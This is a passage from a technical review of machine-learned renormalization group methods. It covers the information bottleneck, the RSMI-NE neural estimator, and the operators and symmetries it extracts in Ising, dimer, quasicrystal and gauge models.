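where V_Λ is the combination of block spins on which H depends. In this example, V_Λ is v₁ for decimation and v₁ + v₂ for the majority rule. The first term is the information that the combination carries about the environment. The second is the part that gets lost when the combination is squeezed into H. The equation follows from the chain rule for mutual information, because H depends on the environment only through V_Λ. For decimation, the numbers are 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and for the majority vote 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 bits. Choosing the most informative combination first and encoding it afterwards would therefore lead to the worse rule. RSMI avoids this by maximizing the difference as a whole.

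Lenggenhager and colleagues found that decimation also performs best when the copying is imperfect and the two block spins interact. Its advantage disappears only when the interaction is so strong that the block spins always agree. In 2018, Koch-Janusz and Ringel had found a similar result for long blocks using their approximate objective. Copying an end spin scored twice as high as a vote between the two ends, and the score of a vote among all the spins shrank towards zero as the block grew.

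In two dimensions, the environment surrounds the block as one connected region. The second model therefore couples all four spins of a block to a single environment variable, so each spin is a noisy reading of it. Averaging the readings reduces the noise. If the environment is up or down with equal odds and each spin independently matches it with probability 0.75, one spin retains 0.19 bits about the environment. A majority vote with ties broken at random is right with probability 0.84 and retains 0.37 bits. Ties also lose less information than in one dimension because they are less frequent. Four independent fair spins tie with probability 0.375, compared with 0.5 for two.

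In the full calculation, the majority rule beat decimation at every interaction strength that Lenggenhager and colleagues examined, although the gap closed when the block spins were strongly coupled. A vote among three of the spins did as well as a vote among all four, and a vote between two did no better than copying one. The model omits the geometry of a real lattice, but it explains why the same objective selects different rules in one and two dimensions.

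### The information bottleneck

A short-ranged Hamiltonian is a sign of a good choice of variables, but it does not identify them. Gordon and colleagues address this by treating RSMI as a case of the information bottleneck. The bottleneck looks for the encoder P(H|V) that solves

min [ I(V:H) − β I(H:E) ].

The first term penalizes all the information that H keeps about the block, and the second rewards the part of that information that concerns the environment. β sets the weight of the second term and is unrelated to temperature.

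When β is small, the best encoder keeps no information about the block and assigns H at random. At a critical value β_c, the benefit of encoding one feature of the block begins to outweigh the penalty, and H starts to depend on that feature. Further features enter at higher values of β. The bottleneck ranks features by how much information they carry about the chosen variable. *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (2021) contrasts this with most formulations of RG, which need an ordering of the system's modes in advance.

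RSMI does not penalize information about the block, but it limits the number of values H can take. It is therefore the information bottleneck in the limit of very large β, with the size of H fixed. Gordon and colleagues ask which feature the bottleneck selects first in a system at its critical point.

### The first feature is the most relevant operator

The calculation uses a lattice wrapped into a long cylinder, with L sites around its circumference. The block occupies a few rings of sites, the buffer the next L_B rings, and the environment lies beyond. The transfer matrix has one row and one column for each possible configuration of a ring, and each entry is the statistical weight for two configurations to be on neighboring rings. Multiplying by the matrix moves one ring along the cylinder, so crossing the buffer takes L_B multiplications.

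Let λ₀ be the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, λ₁ the next, and so on. The λ₀ part describes a block and an environment that are independent. Every other part describes a correlation between them, and each ring of buffer shrinks it by a factor λ_i/λ₀. After a wide buffer, only the λ₁ part is left:

P(v|e) ≈ P(v) [1 + ε r_v r_e], with ε = (λ₁/λ₀)^L_B.

Here r_v is a single number that depends only on the block's ring next to the buffer. It is that ring's entry in the second eigenvector divided by its entry in the first. The number r_e is defined in the same way for the environment's nearest ring, and both have mean 0 and variance 1. However complicated the block is, r_v is the only thing about it that matters for the distant environment.

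A classical result for critical systems identifies r_v physically. On a wide cylinder,

λ_i/λ₀ = exp(−2πΔ_i/L),

where Δ_i is the scaling dimension of the i-th operator. The correlation that fades most slowly therefore belongs to the operator with the lowest scaling dimension, which is the most relevant one. In the Ising model, this operator is the spin, and r_v is the magnetization of the edge ring.

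Substituting the approximation into the bottleneck's equations gives the best encoder:

P(h|v) ∝ P(h) exp(β ε² r_v ⟨r_v⟩_h),

where ⟨r_v⟩_h is the average of r_v over the block configurations that lead to h. The encoder depends on the block only through r_v. The same approximation also covers RSMI directly, because to lowest order in ε it gives

I(H:E) ≈ ½ ε² Σ_h P(h) ⟨r_v⟩_h² nats.

A two-valued H maximizes this by taking one value when r_v is high and the other when r_v is low. For the Ising model, this means H is set by a vote among the edge spins, which is consistent with the edge-weighted filters that the 2018 algorithm learned for large blocks.

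The critical β follows from a consistency condition. Suppose that H is a spin that depends only slightly on the block, with P(h|v) = ½(1 + m h r_v) for a small number m. The average ⟨r_v⟩_h is then mh, because r_v has variance 1. Putting this into the encoder equation gives m = βε²m, so m can first differ from zero when βε² = 1. Hence

1/β_c ≈ ε² = exp(−4πΔ₁L_B/L).

For the two-dimensional Ising model, Δ₁ = 1/8. When the buffer is as long as the circumference, β_c is about 4.8, though the formula is accurate only for wider buffers. The factor exp(−4πΔL_B/L) is then 0.21 for the spin and 0.0000035 for the local energy, which has scaling dimension 1, so even a modest buffer separates the two operators sharply.

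Gordon and colleagues tested the prediction on a critical Ising cylinder with a circumference of three sites, using a block of two rings, a buffer of nine and an environment of one. The eigenvalues of the transfer matrix give β_c = 146.34458. A standard bottleneck algorithm, given only the joint probabilities of block and environment, found the transition between 146.33999 and 146.34999. Above the transition, the compressed spin followed the magnetization of the block's edge, as predicted. This confirms the eigenvalue formula. The link between eigenvalues and scaling dimensions rests on the classical result, and the cylinder is too narrow to test it, since putting Δ₁ = 1/8 into the wide-cylinder formula gives a β_c of about 111.

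The derivation assumes short-range interactions, thermal equilibrium and a single operator with the lowest scaling dimension. The dimer model violates the last assumption because symmetry makes the two components of its electric field equally relevant. The derivation also requires a buffer much wider than the cylinder's circumference, but the 2018 algorithm used one about as wide as the block. Gordon and colleagues name disordered and non-equilibrium systems as promising directions for further work. Gökmen and colleagues use the result to extract operators numerically without running an RG flow.

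### Symmetry and the size of the summary

A good coarse-graining should also respect the symmetries of the system. Flipping every spin in an Ising model without a magnetic field leaves all probabilities unchanged, so flipping a block should flip its block spin. Gordon and colleagues show that, for any such symmetry, transforming the block only relabels the values of H under the best bottleneck encoder. Their argument covers β up to the second transition and requires H to have enough values. They conjecture that the result holds for all β.

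RSMI fixes the number of values H can take in advance, and with too few, the best encoder can break a symmetry. Gordon and colleagues give an example in which the block and the environment each have four states arranged in a circle. Given the block's state, the environment is equally likely to be in that state or in either of the next two. Rotating both circles together leaves the probabilities unchanged. If H has two values, the symmetric choices split the block's states into two pairs and retain 0.057 nats of information about the environment. Splitting them into groups of one and three retains 0.085 nats, so maximizing mutual information selects the uneven split. Allowing H four values removes the problem. For the bottleneck, they advise enlarging H until the objective stops improving.

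## The 2021 algorithm and the operators it extracts

In theory, a coarse-graining rule trained with a wide buffer picks out the most relevant operator. Applying this to large lattices requires a fast, accurate way to maximize mutual information, which the 2018 algorithm lacked. In 2021 Gökmen and colleagues introduced one, the RSMI neural estimator (RSMI-NE). Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues (2021) give more detail in a companion paper, *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation*.

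### Estimating information by matching pairs

The formula for I(H:E) contains the probability of every environment configuration, and there are so many configurations that few occur twice even in a large data set. Estimating the probabilities by counting is therefore very inaccurate. If each environment occurs only once, it appears to determine the H that came with it, and the estimated mutual information equals the entropy of H even when H and E are independent. The 2018 algorithm avoided counting by modelling the probabilities with RBMs, but the approximation was biased.

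RSMI-NE estimates the mutual information between H and the environment E through a matching task. Given an environment and many candidate values of H, a network is trained to pick the value that came from the same configuration. The more information H and E share, the more accurately it can do this.

1. The program takes K configurations and cuts a block and an environment out of each, discarding the buffer.
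2. A filter Λ multiplies each variable in the block by a weight and adds up the results. There is one filter for each component of H.
3. A discretizing step turns each sum into a random spin, with odds that depend on the sum.
4. A second network, the critic, gives a score f(h,e) to every combination of a summary and an environment. K of these pairs are real, and the others are shuffled.
5. The program computes a lower bound on the mutual information from the scores and adjusts the filter and the critic together to raise it.

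The bound, known as InfoNCE, is

I(H:E) ≥ average of (1/K) Σ_j log [ exp f(h_j,e_j) / ( (1/K) Σ_i exp f(h_i,e_j) ) ].

The fraction is the score of the real pair divided by the average score of all K candidates for the same environment. If the critic gives every candidate the same score, the fraction is 1 and the bound is zero. If H is one spin that the environment determines completely, about half of the candidates have the right value. The best critic gives these the same high score, so the fraction is about 2 and the bound is about log 2, or one bit, which is the true mutual information.

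The fraction can never exceed K, so the estimate can never exceed log K. Estimators of this kind become unreliable when the mutual information is large. The ceiling matters little here, because with K = 400 it is about 6 nats, while two binary spins can hold at most log 4, or about 1.4 nats. A small block also limits the mutual information, because H cannot carry more information than the block contains.

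The discretizing step is needed because a real-valued H could carry more information than a spin. As in 2018, however, automatic differentiation gives no useful gradient through a random choice. The Gumbel-softmax trick gets around this. To choose between states with probabilities π_i, one can add a random number g_i from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to each log π_i and take the largest result. This gives exactly the right odds, and the filter weights enter only through log π_i. The program then replaces the choice of the largest by a smooth version,

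exp[(log π_j + g_j)/ε] / Σ_i exp[(log π_i + g_i)/ε].

When ε is small, the output is close to 1 for the winning state and close to 0 for the others, but the gradients are noisy. When ε is large, the gradients are steadier but the output is not spin-like. Training therefore lowers ε gradually, from 0.75 to 0.1 for dimers.

Like the 2018 approximation, InfoNCE underestimates the mutual information, but the error shrinks as the critic improves. The underestimate is guaranteed only on average over fresh samples, whereas Gökmen and colleagues compute their estimates from the batches they train on. An overfitted critic could therefore inflate their estimates.

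The 2021 algorithm is three to four orders of magnitude faster. Training took 35 seconds on 20,000 samples of the critical Ising model and 8 to 34 seconds on 32,400 dimer samples. The largest lattices tested had 256×256 sites.

### From a better RG step to the operators themselves

The 2018 algorithm learned a rule, applied it, and repeated the process on the smaller lattice. Instead of repeating these steps, Gökmen and colleagues widen the buffer, which has a similar effect to moving to a larger scale. The trained filter then represents the operator, so one optimization can replace the whole RG flow.

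The buffer must be wide enough for the correlations of the second most relevant operator to fall below the sampling noise, but narrow enough for those of the most relevant operator to stay above it. In practice, about a dozen sites are enough to find the right operators, and it helps to try several widths.

For the Ising model on a 64×64 lattice with 4×4 blocks, the best filter captured exactly one bit of information below T_c, whatever the buffer width, because distant regions share the direction of the magnetization. Above T_c, the information fell exponentially as the buffer widened. The filter was uniform at low temperature and random at high temperature, and near T_c its weight was on the edge of the block. With a narrow buffer, the edge filter also appeared slightly above and below T_c. As the buffer widened, this filter became random above T_c and uniform below it, just as an RG flow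 leads away from the critical point.

### The interacting dimer model

The main test adds an interaction to the dimer model. Each lattice square with two parallel dimers lowers the energy by one unit. At low temperature, the dimers settle into one of four columnar states, two vertical and two horizontal. Above a transition temperature, which earlier work put at 0.65, the system enters a critical phase in which correlations fall as powers of distance, with exponents that vary with temperature.

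Gökmen and colleagues trained two filters at each temperature. Below the transition, the pair captured log 4 (two bits) of information, the amount needed to identify which of the four states the system is in. Above it, the information fell as a power of the buffer width. The temperature at which this behavior changes matches the known transition temperature, but they do not use it to derive their own value.

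Three kinds of filter appeared in the limiting cases. At low temperature, training returned a columnar filter C and two plaquette filters, P1 and P2, named after the lattice squares. Their signs in the four columnar states are:

| State | C | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | − | − | − |
| Vertical, shifted | − | + | + |
| Horizontal | + | − | + |
| Horizontal, shifted | + | + | − |

Any two of the three filters identify the state, so different runs returned different pairs with the same information. The columnar filter is identical to an order parameter physicists had already constructed by hand. As in 2018, training at high temperature returned the staggered filters, which measure the electric field.

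In the height description, each columnar state corresponds to a value of an angle φ. The plaquette filters measure cos φ and sin φ, up to a constant shift, and the columnar filter measures cos 2φ. The columnar operator's predicted scaling dimension is four times that of the plaquette operator (1/2 against 1/8 at the transition, and 4 against 1 at infinite temperature). Its correlations therefore fade much faster with distance, which explains why the columnar filter disappeared from the results above the transition.

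A trained filter is a function of the configuration, so it can be used like any other operator. Gökmen and colleagues measured how the correlation between plaquette filters decays with distance at infinite temperature. The fitted power was 2.00074, which gives a scaling dimension of 1.00037, close to the predicted 1. They quote no error bar, so the last digits mean little. The columnar correlation was consistent with the predicted r^−8 but fell too fast to fit.

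The plaquette filters also show how the output can mislead. Just above the transition, their average is nonzero on finite lattices, even though this model has no phase with plaquette order and the average vanishes in an infinite system. The lowest-energy disturbance of a columnar state turns one pair of parallel dimers by 90 degrees, and the plaquette filters are insensitive to some combinations of these turns, so their signal fades slowly. The correlations are real, and in the quantum version of the model they are stable. But a user who did not know the theory could have reported a new phase from a single lattice size.

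At intermediate temperatures, the filters mix plaquette and staggered patterns, and the staggered patterns dominate only well above the transition. The electric field's scaling dimension is 1 throughout the critical phase, while the plaquette operator's rises with temperature from 1/8 to 1, so a wide enough buffer should favour the plaquette filters at any finite temperature. The companion paper instead predicts that the electric field will dominate in a large enough system. At high temperature the two dimensions nearly coincide, so the stronger signal at the buffer widths used, at most eight sites, probably determines which filters the algorithm finds.

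### Symmetries from repeated runs

Training starts from random weights, so repeated runs can produce different filters that capture equal amounts of information. The companion paper uses this collection of filters, called the filter ensemble, to look for symmetries. Gökmen and colleagues ran the optimization 500 times at each temperature and plotted every filter by its overlap with chosen reference patterns.

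In the ordered phase, the plot against P1 and P2 had four outer peaks, at ±P1 and ±P2, and a central peak from the columnar filter. Rotating the lattice by 90 degrees moves each outer peak to the position of the next, and shifting the lattice by one site also permutes them. The peaks reproduce the symmetries that the columnar states break. Just above the transition, the central peak vanished, a sign that the rotation symmetry had returned.

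At high temperature, the plot against the two field components was a ring. Every rotated pair of field filters captured the same information. The lattice itself looks the same only after quarter turns, so the ring reflects a continuous symmetry that exists only in the large-scale theory. Each run returns one point on the ring, so a single run could not have revealed this symmetry.

The ensemble also helps separate mixed filters. Gökmen and colleagues took filters from temperatures between 0.7 and 3.7, where no pure pattern appeared, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a data set varies most. The leading directions were the pure plaquette and staggered patterns.

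They chose the number of components in H by adding more until the mutual information stopped rising. For the dimers, it stopped rising at two components, both in the ordered phase and at high temperature. At high temperature, one component captured half as much information as two. A third component's filter was only a combination of the first two filters.

### A system out of equilibrium

RSMI-NE needs samples but no Hamiltonian, so it can also be applied to systems that are not in thermal equilibrium. The companion paper tries this on a chain of 256 sites that hold units of mass. Single units chip off a site and move to a neighbour at a fixed rate, while the whole mass of a site moves and merges with its neighbour's at a relative rate w. The mass stays spread out when w is small, but a sizeable share of it collects on a single site when w is large.

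With a buffer of eight sites, the maximum information settled at different values in the two phases and peaked slightly at the transition. The best filter averaged the mass of the block at every w, so the filter's form did not mark the transition. The proof linking filters to operators does not cover such systems, for which Gökmen and colleagues suggest adding a buffer in time as well as in space.

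### Quasicrystals and random graphs

On a regular lattice, the method uses the same filter for every block. Gökmen, Biswas and colleagues (2023), in *Compression theory for inhomogeneous systems*, extended it to irregular networks by training a separate filter for each kind of block and measuring the buffer's width in links.

They applied the algorithm to an open question about dimers on the Ammann–Beenker tiling, a pattern of squares and rhombi that never repeats but contains larger copies of itself, each 1+√2 (about 2.4) times as large as the last. Researchers had already conjectured that the dimers also look the same after suitable rescalings.

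The researchers drew a block around each vertex of a larger copy and added bits to H until the mutual information stopped rising. Where eight links meet, this took four bits, but only eight of the 16 possible codes occurred, all equally often. The codes form a ring in which neighbours differ by one bit, and turning the block by 45 degrees moves each code one step along. H therefore encodes a direction along one of the eight links. Three bits would be enough to number eight directions, but each bit is the sign of one weighted sum, so it can only split the circle of directions in two with a line through the centre. Three such lines make only six sectors, so distinguishing eight directions takes four.

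The hands on neighbouring vertices were paired. When one pointed at its neighbour, the neighbour nearly always pointed back, and no other hand pointed at either. The pairs thus form larger dimers that obey the original rule of one dimer per vertex. The pattern held at magnifications of about 5.8 and 34, the second and fourth powers of 1+√2. At odd powers, the information was about half as large and no clear clock hands appeared, although the tiling also repeats at those scales. These results are strong numerical evidence for the conjecture at even powers. One of the filters covered 2,760 links, too many to design by hand.

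A second test used random graphs in which neighbouring spins have lower energy when they differ. The nodes of each graph initially fell into two groups, with links only between the groups. The researchers then crossed some links to disrupt this division. The filters still recovered the groups, and the spins still ordered at low temperature, with up to 7.5% of the graph's faces altered.

Finding the best such division is a hard problem called max-cut. On graphs of 1,084 nodes with 5% of the faces altered, the division from RSMI-NE cut about 95% as many links as the best one. A simple local search found the best division but took longer on large graphs. Gökmen and colleagues note that their result beats the 87% that the Goemans–Williamson algorithm guarantees in the worst case, but they do not report how that algorithm performs on these graphs.

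### A missing operator

Oppenheim, Koch-Janusz and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning the Operator Content of the Critical Self-Dual Ising-Higgs Gauge Model*, extracted operators beyond the leading ones. They replaced the weighted sums with nonlinear networks and removed each operator from the search after finding it, so that the next run would find a less relevant one.

They studied a three-dimensional model with spins on both the sites and the links of a cubic lattice. Two lines of phase transitions meet at one point of its phase diagram, and physicists disagree about the theory that describes this point. According to one conjecture, the theory has a continuous symmetry that the lattice model lacks. Such a symmetry implies a conserved current, an operator with three components and a scaling dimension of exactly 2.

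As a control, Oppenheim and colleagues applied the method to a model known to have such a current, and it found the current with a scaling dimension of 2.02 ± 0.03. In the disputed model, it found operators with dimensions of 1.24, 1.54 and 2.20 ± 0.06, close to the 1.222, 1.502 and 2.222 expected for two known operators and the spatial derivatives of the first. It found no such current, and they concluded that the conjecture was wrong.

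Bonati, Pelissetto and Vicari, who had proposed the conjecture, accept the numerical results but reject the conclusion in *Comment on Machine Learning the Operator Content of the Critical Self-Dual Ising-Higgs* (2024). Their theory uses a transformed set of variables. They argue that in the original variables the current would be nonlocal, meaning that no function of a small region could represent it. A search over functions of a block would therefore miss it even if it existed.

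Oppenheim and colleagues had acknowledged that they would miss operators larger than the block, and had found their results stable when they varied the block size. But varying the block size cannot reveal an operator that is too large for any block. The result therefore rules out a local current, while the conjecture requires only a nonlocal one. In any use of RSMI, an operator's absence from the results is evidence against its existence only if the chosen block and network can express it.

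### Other ways to learn a coarse-graining

Estimating mutual information is still the most delicate part of RSMI-NE, and some rival methods avoid it. *Application of deep neural networks for computing the renormalization group flow* models the discarded variables as independent Gaussian noise, so they share no information by construction and the network only has to learn a transformation that fits the data.

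Cotler and Rezchikov (2022), in *Renormalization Group Flow as Optimal Transport*, start from the continuous form of RG. They prove that a standard equation for the flow describes steepest descent of a relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, where steepness depends on how far probability has to move. This makes the flow an optimization problem that neural networks can help to solve. However, the physicist has to specify the coarse-graining scheme in advance, whereas RSMI is a way of choosing one.

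*Diffusion-Guided Renormalization of Neural Systems via Tensor Networks* (2025) coarse-grains simulated networks of neurons by merging them in pairs. At the best setting, this made the system ten times smaller while its total entropy stayed roughly constant. RSMI does not aim to preserve total entropy.

The RSMI-NE tests on dimers, spins and masses all used simulated data, but the 2021 papers note that the algorithm can also take measurements as input, and suggest rainfall records as a candidate. Any such use needs a meaningful notion of distance, because the buffer separates near from far. Distance has an obvious meaning for rainfall but not inside an artificial neural network. Greenspan and colleagues, who want to use RG ideas to interpret such networks, suggest that "nearby" could mean neighbouring pixels or words, links in a graph of the data, or similarity between internal representations.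 They warn that a poor choice could produce cryptic descriptions in which everything interacts with everything else.
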